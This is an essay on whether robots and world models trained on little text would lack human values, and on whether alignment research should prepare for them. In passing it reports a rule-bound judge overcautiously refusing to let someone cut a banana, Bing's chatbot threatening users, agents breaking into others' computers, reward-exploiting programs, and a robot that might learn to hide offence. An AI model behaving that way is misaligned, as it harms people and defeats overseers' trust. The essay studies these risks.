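The caption "A waiter starts to clear a plate but leaves it because the woman wants to finish her meal" adds an intention that no single frame shows. Over thousands of clips, a model could link "wants to finish" with food on the plate and a fork within reach, and learn to predict that the person will start eating again. A robot needs this concept to recognise a slow eater. But the caption does not establish whether taking the plate would have been wrong, since a waiter might also leave a plate because it is too hot to hold.

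The caption "A waiter tries to take a woman's plate while she is eating. She frowns and covers it, and he apologises" includes people's reactions, which are much better evidence of a norm than the act alone. The model could learn that people object when their plates are taken early and that those who take them apologise. It might not apply this to pulling a half-read newspaper out of someone's hands, because the caption doesn't explain what the two acts have in common. A novelist would probably tell the reader that the waiter had treated her as if she were in his way.

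Even the third caption only improves the model's predictions, so Byrnes's point about the ice cream queue applies to it too.

The captions in robot datasets mostly resemble the first example. Zhou and colleagues give three captions for one recording, each with a different level of detail. The brief one is "Pick up the snack." The most detailed adds the colour of the package, what each hand does, and the order of the actions. A detailed caption of the restaurant clip, written by the same rules, might describe the right hand touching the rim of the plate and withdrawing while the left hand held a tray, but it still wouldn't include the reason.

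Captions also supply much less text than language models are trained on. SWAM's collection has about 4.4 million recordings. Ten detailed 26-word captions for each recording would total roughly 1.1 billion words, while even the small language models in the alignment pretraining experiment were each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

Speech in a video can supply some of what captions leave out. In *SOCIAL CAPTION*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) asked models 943 multiple-choice questions about 145 one-minute videos of people interacting, such as why an audience is laughing. Adding a transcript of the speech improved every model, with gains ranging from less than one point to about 12 points. InternVL3, the best of the smaller video models, rose from 67.2% to 73.8%. A language model that saw only the transcript scored 64.6%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 85% for ordinary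 people. Mathur and colleagues didn't test the text-only model without the transcript, so some of its score may come from the wording of the questions and answers.

Developers could get richer captions with little extra effort. Zhou and colleagues had two vision-language models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Seed 2.1 Pro, split recordings into steps and describe them. The same models could also describe people's reactions and the likely reasons for them, and their judgements would pass on some of what they learned from text. But they might invent reasons. A vision-language model that has read many stories about rude waiters might see an insult in a harmless misunderstanding, and the video model would learn the mistake.

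### What better captions did for a robot

The SWAM experiments are the most direct evidence here of how captions affect an agent. Zhou and colleagues pretrained versions of the model on the same mixture of first-person video and recordings from handheld grippers, changing only the captions. Each version then learned the RoboTwin tasks from the same 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes. The tests used either similar scenes or ones with different backgrounds, clutter, lighting, table heights and camera positions.

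| Captions during pretraining | Success in similar scenes | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One brief caption per recording | 81.4% | 45.0% |
| One detailed caption per recording | 82.0% | 51.6% |
| A brief caption for each step | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| A medium caption for each step | 82.1% | 49.6% |
| A detailed caption for each step | 83.7% | 53.5% |
| The same, plus the surroundings and lighting | 83.9% | 55.0% |
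| Detailed captions, shuffled among the steps of a recording | 83.0% | 52.0% |

Captions hardly mattered in familiar scenes but helped the robot cope with unfamiliar ones. Replacing brief captions with detailed ones for each step raised the success rate in altered scenes by 6.3 points, or 79 more successes in 1,250 attempts, which is too many to attribute to chance. Shuffling the captions lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points, or 19 attempts, which could be chance, so it is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' claim that words must match the right moment. A shuffled caption still describes the right room and many of the right objects, so much of the benefit may come from naming what is there.

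A second comparison used nine sets of robot recordings, in which 145,430 recordings shared just 592 instructions. A model pretrained with the original instructions succeeded 50.8% of the time in altered scenes. Giving each instruction 100 paraphrases raised this to 54.8%, and writing a detailed description of each recording raised it to 56.2%. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from varying the wording, which added no information about any particular recording. Zhou and colleagues think that action training can damage the links between words and pictures that the model learned as a video generator, and that rich language helps preserve them.

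All of this concerns skill, but the words attached to the footage affected what the robot could do in new places, so captions that mention people's reactions might affect how it treats people there. The same experiment could test this by giving two models identical restaurant footage, captioning only the movements for one and including people's reactions for the other, then counting how often each robot waits.

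### Words that steer a video generator

In a video generator, the caption helps determine what the model predicts. A text encoder, usually a network that has already learned from a large body of writing, turns the words into numbers, and the generator consults these while it draws each part of the video. If $h$ is the video so far, $P$ the words and $v$ a possible continuation, a perfectly trained generator would follow

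$$p(v \mid h, P) \;\propto\; p(v \mid h)\; p(P \mid v, h).$$

The first factor on the right is how often that continuation happens. The second is how likely a caption writer is to describe it in those words. An instruction such as "clear the table considerately" therefore favours continuations that caption writers would call considerate. If they are equally likely to use that word for every continuation, it has no effect.

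A real generator might do better, because its text encoder was trained on many uses of "considerately" and probably represents it much like "gently" and "carefully", which captions do use. The generator could then treat "considerately" as one of those words. A concept that reaches a generator this way is likely to be shown as the most similar visible quality, so the diner would probably get a robot that takes her plate slowly and quietly while she is still eating.

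Captions can also teach a model to predict how people act. A generator trained on thousands of clips captioned "comforting a friend" has learned what people do when they comfort someone. But a generator can still produce the wrong scene even when its encoder represents the prompt correctly, and the generators in MindWorldBench often failed to reflect a belief stated in the prompt.

If a robot acts out the video it predicts, as SWAM and DreamZero do, the conduct it predicts becomes its own disposition to act. In SWAM, language reaches the actions only through the video part. Zhou and colleagues compared this design with one that also fed the text directly to the action part, and SWAM's design succeeded in 57.4% of altered scenes, against 52.5%. They suggest that a new text connection can interfere with what the video part has already learned. This is a good reason to use SWAM's design, but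 an instruction about consent or ownership may hardly change the predicted video, and so may have little effect on what the robot does.

### What a robot forgets when it learns to act

A robot can also get language from the model it is built on. A vision-language-action model starts with whatever concepts and predictions its pretrained weights contain, and robot training then changes them.

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model, with two Physical Intelligence robot policies built on it. They asked all three models questions about pictures, including scenes a robot might face, and tested them on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The last row averages three groups of tasks.

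| Test | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 | PaliGemma and π0.5 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures | 53.8% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 48.7% |
| State of objects in a robot's scene | 44.4% | 15.5% | 8.8% | 32.3% |
| Where objects are in a robot's scene | 21.7% | 5.7% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Robot tasks completed | 0% | 80.0% | 91.3% | 90.2% |

Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 on language tasks alongside robot data, and it still lost most of its ability to answer questions. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, found the same loss in Qwen3-VL. Its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% before robot training to 0.04% afterwards. Mixing equal amounts of robot data and ordinary questions about images didn't prevent the decline.

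A model that guessed yes or no on POPE would be right about half the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the robot model had stopped giving usable answers, which doesn't show that it had stopped recognizing objects. These policies follow written instructions, so they must retain some connection between words and objects. The tests measure how well a network can talk about a scene, and its movements may draw on concepts it can no longer put into words.

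The last column of the table shows that a network can have both abilities. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of the robot policy and split the difference in each layer into separate directions of change, ranked by size. The merged layer is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ is PaliGemma's layer, each $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction of change, and $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. They adjusted only the $\alpha_k$, using robot recordings and PaliGemma's own descriptions of the scenes. Simply averaging PaliGemma with π0-FAST gave 21.7% on the questions and no successful robot tasks at all. The merged model's language came back from the original PaliGemma, so its recovery doesn't show that the robot policy had secretly kept it. It also did its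 robot tasks in the same benchmark that supplied the recordings.

Other developers try to prevent the loss. Yu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the vision-language model beside a trainable one that learns to act and can draw on the frozen copy. With one of their two starting models, this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the robot's movements in ordinary words, so that training needs only small changes to the weights. It reports that the model kept its core abilities in over 800 trials on real robots. *LangForce* (2026) rewards a policy for making its actions depend on the instruction. This raised average success on the same four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the policy kept its general abilities when it received language instructions. The loss evidently results from how developers train these robots, and they can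 reduce it.

None of these studies tested whether a robot policy still distinguishes a gift from a theft or declines a harmful request. Assistants learn to refuse mostly from post-training in conversation. Robot training rewards the model for carrying out every instruction it sees, which mainly teaches it to obey, so there is little reason to expect the habit of refusing to survive, even if the model keeps its vocabulary.

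### Language models that write rules and check plans

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use it to approve or reject actions that the robot's policy proposes. The language model then brings concepts, predictions and something like dispositions into the system, since it tends to reject harmful plans. The policy gains none of these unless developers also train it on the language model's decisions.

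Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested such judges at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules included in the judge's prompt. The team's ASIMOV benchmark presents situations and instructions, many drawn from American hospital injury reports, and compares the judge's verdicts with people's. In one situation, a robot chef must decide whether to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

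The team generated most of its rules automatically. Starting from a harmless photograph of a home or office, a language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator drew it. The language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and a rule against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. It could also amend a rule by coming up with a case where following it would be wrong. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law tells the robot to minimise harm.

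Sermanet and colleagues also told the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. This shows how much of its judgement comes from the constitution and how much from the model itself.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
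| "Most Humans", two lines | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 rules inspired by science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The rules made little difference when the model acting as judge had good values. Two lines did almost as well as 298,000 characters, because the model had already learned what people think of leaving a stove on. With its values reversed, the longer constitutions helped much more. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that short constitutions "rely more on the base model being well-intended". The first row exaggerates the contrast, because without rules the team asked the model whether an instruction was desirable, which depends directly on its sense of good and bad.

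The reversed judge comes closest here to an agent that has to get its values from the rules. But it understood every word of those rules, which gave it a great advantage over an agent trained on little text. Gemini models also wrote the rules, most of the test situations and the verdicts, so all three may share blind spots that human labels only partly catch.

Rules also need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the judge refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues accept that constitutions must be combined with common sense. They still want written rules because people can read and change them, different models can share them, and a small model on a robot may lack the knowledge to work without them.

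### Judging from pictures instead of words

The judge in these tests usually received a written description of the proposed action, whereas a robot's judge would have to recognise a good deal from camera images. *MM-SCALE* (2026) was built on the observation that an act described in the same words can be acceptable in one picture and wrong in another. It pairs each image with several written scenarios and records whether people's ratings depended on the words, the picture or both.

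Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models the same moral dilemmas in three forms. The first was plain text, and the second was a picture in the style of a video game with the dilemma written on it. In the third, the model described the picture and copied out the writing, then decided from its own notes. In one set of dilemmas, they varied how many lives an action would save and sacrifice, from one saved for ten lost to ten saved for one lost.

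When given text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio of people saved to people killed and 60% at the best. When given pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA 34B rarely acted in the text version and nearly always did in the picture version, even when acting killed more people than it saved. Most models still responded to the number of people affected when they worked from their own descriptions of the pictures, so those descriptions seem to have included the relevant facts.

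Models were also less reluctant to use one person as a means of saving others when shown pictures. For Llama, the effect of this factor on the log odds of acting went from −0.42 with text to −0.24 with descriptions and +0.06 with pictures, so a written description preserved only part of the reluctance. Yang and colleagues compare this with fast, intuitive thinking in people. A simpler explanation is that models may give the writing in a busy picture less weight when they decide, even though all of them could copy it accurately when asked. The description condition also made the model write the dilemma out before answering.

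Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers more consistently across the three forms, and the larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one, so the gap may narrow with better training. But Gemini often refused to answer text prompts and almost never refused when shown a picture, so developers can't assume that refusals learned in conversation will carry over to camera images.

Models show a similar gap in recognizing physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on an updated ASIMOV benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On short generated videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini. The written and filmed scenarios were different, which may explain some of the gap. In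 another test, models had to point to objects in a picture while respecting a robot's stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They broke the limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

These models are a year old, and giving them more time to reason helped, but a robot may not have that time. Jindal and colleagues point out that robots need small, fast models, and GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at recognising risks in text. Good judgement about a single moment may not be enough either, because some plans become dangerous only over several steps. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,092 test tasks about single moments and 540 that unfold over time, along with 40,000 examples for training models to choose safely.

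### Could a few well-chosen words be enough?

Thin captions might not matter if the text encoder already represents human life well, because they would only have to connect its concepts to the video model's. Suppose the two networks' features differ only by a linear map, so that $w = Mz$ for clip features $z$ and text features $w$. If $z$ has 1,000 entries, about 1,000 sufficiently varied captioned clips would determine $M$. Every other word in the encoder's vocabulary would then have a place in the video model's features, including words that no caption used.

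Real networks aren't related so neatly, but some evidence points this way. Garcia and Isik doubled V-JEPA 2.1's agreement with people's social judgements by training it on a sentence model's representations of the captions for only 200 clips. Sermanet and colleagues' 77-character constitution also shows that a short phrase can do a lot when the model reading it has the right background. A robot working among people might well need only a sentence like "leave the plates of anyone who hasn't finished".

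A map from video features to language can only connect concepts to distinctions that the features already contain. A model can attach words to food left on a plate because the food is visible, but consent that a patient gave an hour earlier isn't in the picture. The small amount of language would also have to affect what the robot does, which takes further training or a judge to evaluate its actions.

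On this view, the text prior is in the encoder or in a judge separate from the robot. That may work well for a household robot, but it works less well for an agent that has to decide within half a second or whose plans are too complicated to describe to the judge in words.

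## Whether alignment research should prepare now for agents trained on little text

A robot that has a language model check its plans needs only modest additions to today's alignment methods, because the language model has already learned about human values from text. An agent with no language model in it would need methods that mostly don't exist yet. The few such agents that exist can do very little, so alignment researchers have to decide whether to prepare for more capable ones now or wait until someone builds them.

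### Reasons to start early

Most current alignment methods assume a system that writes and plays a character. Developers put principles into English and train a model to follow them. They also read its written reasoning for signs of cheating and strengthen a decent persona that the model learned from human text. V-JEPA 2-AC does not fit this assumption because it writes nothing and has no persona.

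Researchers could build on training from human comparisons, which began with agents that didn't use language. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The same method could also train a robot to clear tables, but it rewards whatever looks right in a clip of a second or two, and a viewer could easily miss that a diner hadn't finished eating.

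That history gives a rough idea of how long a new method takes. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human comparisons, reached the public in late 2022, five years after the backflip. Tech Brew (2025) quotes LeCun telling an MIT symposium that world models would be the dominant AI architecture "within three to five years", which means between late 2028 and late 2030. If he is right and the next method also takes five years, work that starts in 2027 will be ready in 2032, after world models have become dominant. The five-year estimate rests on one case, though, and researchers might move faster with AI to help them. LeCun's forecast may also be biased, since he has a company to promote.

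The loss of the text prior could also go unnoticed until late. Problems with language models showed up early because the models talk. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, threatened people when it could do very little to them. A robot arm that stacks cups would look the same whether or not it had any regard for people. Household robots would reveal the problem fairly soon, because people would complain if a robot snatched their plates. Developers would then penalize taking plates, but the robot would still have no regard for a guest asleep in the armchair. An agent that runs a chemical plant might not deal with people until an emergency, so the problem could stay hidden until then.

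Little published work would reveal a lack of human values in agents trained on little text. Robot studies mostly count completed tasks, and the main tests of norms in physical settings require an agent that can read. Even a few researchers could therefore make a noticeable difference.

### Reasons to wait

The most capable AI systems in late 2026 are language models, and agents built on them have already broken into other organisations' computers. A researcher who works on agents trained on little text is not working on that problem. Investors expect language models to stay ahead. They are committing trillions of dollars to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

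Robots also still rely on language training, since SWAM, DreamZero and π0.5 all start from components trained with it. If home robots are developed from these models, the urgent problem is how to preserve what they learned from language, which Yu and colleagues and others already study.

Work done before a system exists can also turn out not to fit it. Suppose an engineer had trained a classifier in 2025 to detect unfinished meals from V-JEPA 2's frozen features. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that keeps adjusting itself during use, because a frozen one mispredicts and fails when the physics of its simulated maze changes. If robots adopt this approach, the features the classifier relies on could change, and somebody would have to keep retraining it. The labelled clips of diners used to train it would still be useful.

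Earlier safety research has a similarly mixed record. Writers who imagined a machine whose values had to be written line by line didn't foresee chatbots that learn manners from novels. But the loophole-exploiting programs that DeepMind collected in 2020 look much like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Research on how optimisers exploit flaws in their objectives remained more useful after the change of architecture than research that assumed one kind of system.

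### What world-model companies have built

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company "starts with fundamental research" and isn't the kind that can release a product in three months. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, had raised $1.23 billion by February, as The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* reports. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 13 November, when the shares were worth about $8 billion, and that Li's team will continue its research inside AMD.

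General Intuition, which trains models on recordings of people playing video games, has raised more than $650 million in a year, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. That brings the three companies' total to about $2.9 billion, well under 1% of the trillions going to language-model developers, though a commitment can cover spending planned years ahead. More funding may follow, since *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that a company founded by former members of Google DeepMind's Genie team was negotiating with investors.

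The models these developers have released mostly take in text. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes Atlas, which became available to outside developers on 12 November, as a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. PAN 2, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released the day before, predicts a video from a starting scene and a written description of an action, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced on 27 October, generates a photorealistic world that users can walk through and change by typing. A Gemini language model can direct it by planning steps and checking frames, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4*. In an experiment described in The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, Gemini 4 Argon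 broke robot tasks into steps, and Genie 4 simulated them. In both cases the language model decides what should happen, so what it learned about people from text can still affect the plan.

General Intuition comes closer to building an agent trained on little text. It trained a world model called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the football video game Rocket League to predict how the match will respond to players' key presses. The company also trains models to choose actions. Its data comes from a platform where people upload billions of game clips a year. An agent that learned to act from those clips would be copying people who are trying to win.

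These companies disclose different amounts about their systems, so it is hard to judge how much text the systems depend on. World Labs' description of Atlas would fit a model that learned from 1% text or from 30%. General Intuition has opened its models to a limited group of partners, and Genie 4 went first to trusted testers. PAN 2 is the exception, since the institute published its weights and full training code. It is also hard to learn much from the label "world model". LeBrun joked in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. By September, Runway, a video-generation company, was selling an "Interface World Model" that draws screens.

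### What LeCun's own group finds

The most useful evidence about these models' limits comes from researchers who believe in them. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a testing platform by Lucas Maes, LeCun and ten others, measures how well world models perform when something in the scene changes. In one test, a simulated agent has to push an object into a target position. According to Tech Times, one model succeeded about 50.8% of the time in the normal scene, about 12% when the team changed the agent's colour, and about 6% when they changed the background colour. Adding a few irrelevant squares also hurt every model they tried, and a person walking into a kitchen would change the picture far more than that. These are simulated tests of small models, and nobody has independently repeated them.

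Maes and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans would work. Under strong changes to the scene, the errors for successful and failed plans overlapped heavily. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), an October preprint on LeWorldModel, one of the models in that study, reached a similar conclusion. Measuring a video model's surprise may therefore not show whether an agent will follow norms. A model might show high surprise when a waiter takes a full plate, and a planner that uses the model might take the plate anyway.

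A second paper from LeCun's group gives more reason to think such models could be inspected. David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a JEPA-type model can recover the hidden variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. Where this holds, a linear probe could read those variables off the features, which would make guardrails much easier to write. The proof assumes that the hidden variables follow a bell curve and that the data covers the possible situations evenly. When the researchers trained a model on pictures of a robot arm in evenly spread positions, it recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. When they used pictures of an arm that a reinforcement-learning policy was steering towards a goal, $R^2$ never went above 0.5.

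People in videos are also pursuing goals, so footage of human life is probably closer to the second case. Whether a diner has finished is a yes-or-no variable, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the variables that considerate behaviour depends on.

These findings make it less likely that agents trained on little text will take the lead within a year or two, but they are weaker evidence about 2030. LeCun, Balestriero and three colleagues have already proposed H-JEPA, a way to plan further ahead in which a high-level model aims at the goal and passes its predictions to a lower-level model as sub-goals (TuttoTech, *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo*, 2026). Such an agent would set its own intermediate goals without human approval, whereas people had to choose them for V-JEPA 2-AC.

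### An allocation example

One small calculation can represent both the arguments for starting now and those for waiting. The numbers are invented, and only the way they combine matters.

Suppose that a researcher can spend a year either on language models or on text-light agents. Count a year of work on language models as worth 1 if language models stay in the lead and, for now, 0 if they don't. Let $p$ be the probability that text-light agents take the lead. Let $v$ be the value of a year of early work on them if they do, and $s$ the share of a normal year's value that the same work has if language models stay ahead. The year on text-light agents is then worth $pv + (1-p)s$, against $1-p$ for the year on language models. Dividing the first by the second gives

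$$\text{relative value} = s + v\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A year of work on text-light agents is the better choice when this relative value exceeds 1. Suppose $p = 10\%$ and $v = 3$, assuming that early work in a nearly empty field is worth more than another year in a crowded one. If only 30% of the work would also help with language models, the relative value is $0.3 + 0.33 = 0.63$, and the researcher should stay with language models. If 80% would help, it is 1.13, and the researcher should switch.

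The table gives the probability $p$ above which the text-light year wins.

| Share that also helps language models | Early work worth 1 | Early work worth 3 | Early work worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 23% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

LeCun's probability would be above the threshold in every cell, and so presumably would that of Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to replace language models. Someone who puts the probability at 5% would never choose a project in the top row but would choose one in the bottom row if early work were worth 3 or more. The share therefore affects the decision most. People disagree widely about $p$, and $v$ is a guess that nobody can check in advance, but a research team can choose a project with a high share, which makes the disagreement about $p$ matter much less.

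The assumption that language-model work would be worthless in the other future is too pessimistic, since methods for overseeing powerful planners would probably carry over. If that work kept a value of $u$, $v-u$ would replace $v$ in the formula. With $u = 0.5$, the middle cell of the table rises from 14% to 17%.

The calculation also has the odd feature that every researcher should make the same choice, because it takes no account of crowding. Suppose instead that 100 researchers divide themselves between the two problems, that each doubling of the people on a problem adds the same benefit, and that early work gets no bonus. If $T$ of them work on text-light agents, they should choose $T$ to maximise

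$$(1-p)\ln\big(100 - T + sT\big) + p \ln T, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad T = \frac{100\,p}{1-s},$$

up to a maximum of 100. With $p = 10\%$, ten people should work on text-light agents if nothing they do helps with language models, twenty if half of it does, and fifty if 80% does. The last figure is too high in practice, because a field runs out of projects with so much overlap. The formula also treats a problem with nobody on it as infinitely bad, so it always sends somebody. But it captures the sensible idea that a 10% chance justifies a small group and that overlap justifies a larger one.

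### Projects with a large overlap

*Tests of norm-following that need no language.* Researchers could put a robot in a simulated dining room and count how often it takes the diner's plate. The score would be

$$C = P(\text{takes plate} \mid \text{she has finished}) - P(\text{takes plate} \mid \text{she is still eating}).$$

A perfectly considerate robot scores 1. One that ignores the diner scores 0. So does one that never takes plates, though a simple count of rude acts would rate it as perfect. If the robot takes finished plates half the time and unfinished ones 20% of the time, about 40 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The team should repeat the runs with a different tablecloth, because world models cope badly with new backgrounds. New simulators make this easier, since a Genie 4 user can add a person to a running scene by typing a sentence. But the simulated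 diners would behave as the generator predicts, and Li and colleagues found that video generators often get people's beliefs wrong, so some runs would need real people.

The same test is useful even if language models stay in the lead. The robot policies that Aissi and colleagues examined could barely answer questions after robot training, so a test that requires an answer in words would reveal little about them, while watching what they do with the plate works for any robot.

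Nobody has compared a broadly capable agent trained on video alone with a matched agent that also had text. The two would need the same design and the same robot recordings. They should also be equally skilled, because a clumsy robot knocks over glasses whatever its values, and the agent without text would probably need extra video to catch up. Outside groups might be able to start from PAN 2's published training code for the video part, but PAN 2 takes actions as written descriptions, so a version without text would need another way to represent them.

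If the twins treated people equally well, there would be much less reason to worry about text-light agents, and $v$ would fall. If the text-free twin treated people much worse, developers of language-based robots would learn how much worse their robots could behave when robot training erases the language. Either result would help settle the dispute between the Cosmos Institute's essay and its critics about how much of chatbots' good conduct comes from text. This is the most expensive of the projects, and a result from small models might not hold for large ones.

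A robot could learn rewards from people's reactions, such as a diner covering her plate or leaning away. Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward would need signals like these from guests who give no explicit feedback. The robot may learn to prevent the reaction without avoiding the offence, but researchers can test for this by keeping one signal out of training. For example, they could train on facial expressions and then have someone privately ask the guests the next day how dinner went. If frowns became rarer but the answers didn't improve, the robot would have learned to hide what it does.

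Chatbots have the same fault when they learn to flatter the people who rate their answers, so a method that catches it in a robot would probably help with language models too. A classifier for one video model's features, or a reward function modelled on human social drives, helps much less with language models. Those projects make sense mainly for people who think agents trained on little text are likely.

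### Signs that should change the priority

The share of text in an agent's training data is the most obvious sign of how urgent this preparation is, but it can mislead. A robot might learn from a million hours of video and only a few thousand sentences, yet depend on a text encoder trained on a large part of the internet. Two better tests are whether any component between the camera and the motors learned from language, and how the robot's behaviour changes when engineers remove it. As of late 2026, Atlas, PAN 2 and the Gemini-directed version of Genie 4 all have language built in, which keeps the priority low. Preparation would become much more urgent if a robot without any such component worked well in unfamiliar homes, or if evidence showed that leaving text out makes robots more capable, as it seemed to when Dreamer 4 was compared with the Gemma policy in Minecraft.

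It also matters whether the agent copies people or searches for whatever actions reach its goal. The market currently favours copying. Humyn Labs, which collects recordings of human actions for robot developers, claims to have reached more than $50 million in annualised revenue within six months of starting, according to Mint's *Physical AI startup Humyn Labs raises $47 million in Series A funding*. Runway's robot model, Praxis-1, learns first from video, and customers then train it on their own robots, according to *Runway*, a sponsored essay by the company's co-chief executive, Germanidis. Alignment researchers should worry more if companies stop buying recordings of people because planners do better without them, or if planners that choose their own sub-goals, like H-JEPA, move from simulated mazes into workplaces.

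The third thing to watch is how heavily developers rely on RL and what limits it. Reward can weaken habits copied from people, so a shrinking penalty for departing from the copied policy is a bad sign even if the agent still starts from human recordings. Simulated worlds make RL cheaper because a robot can fail repeatedly without breaking anything. Genie 4's worlds stay consistent for up to two minutes, which is double Genie 3's limit but still too short for clearing a table after dinner. If that limit reached an hour, developers could reward a robot for whole evenings of work among simulated guests, and some would be tempted to skip the human recordings. A capable robot trained that way would be the strongest reason to move people onto this problem.
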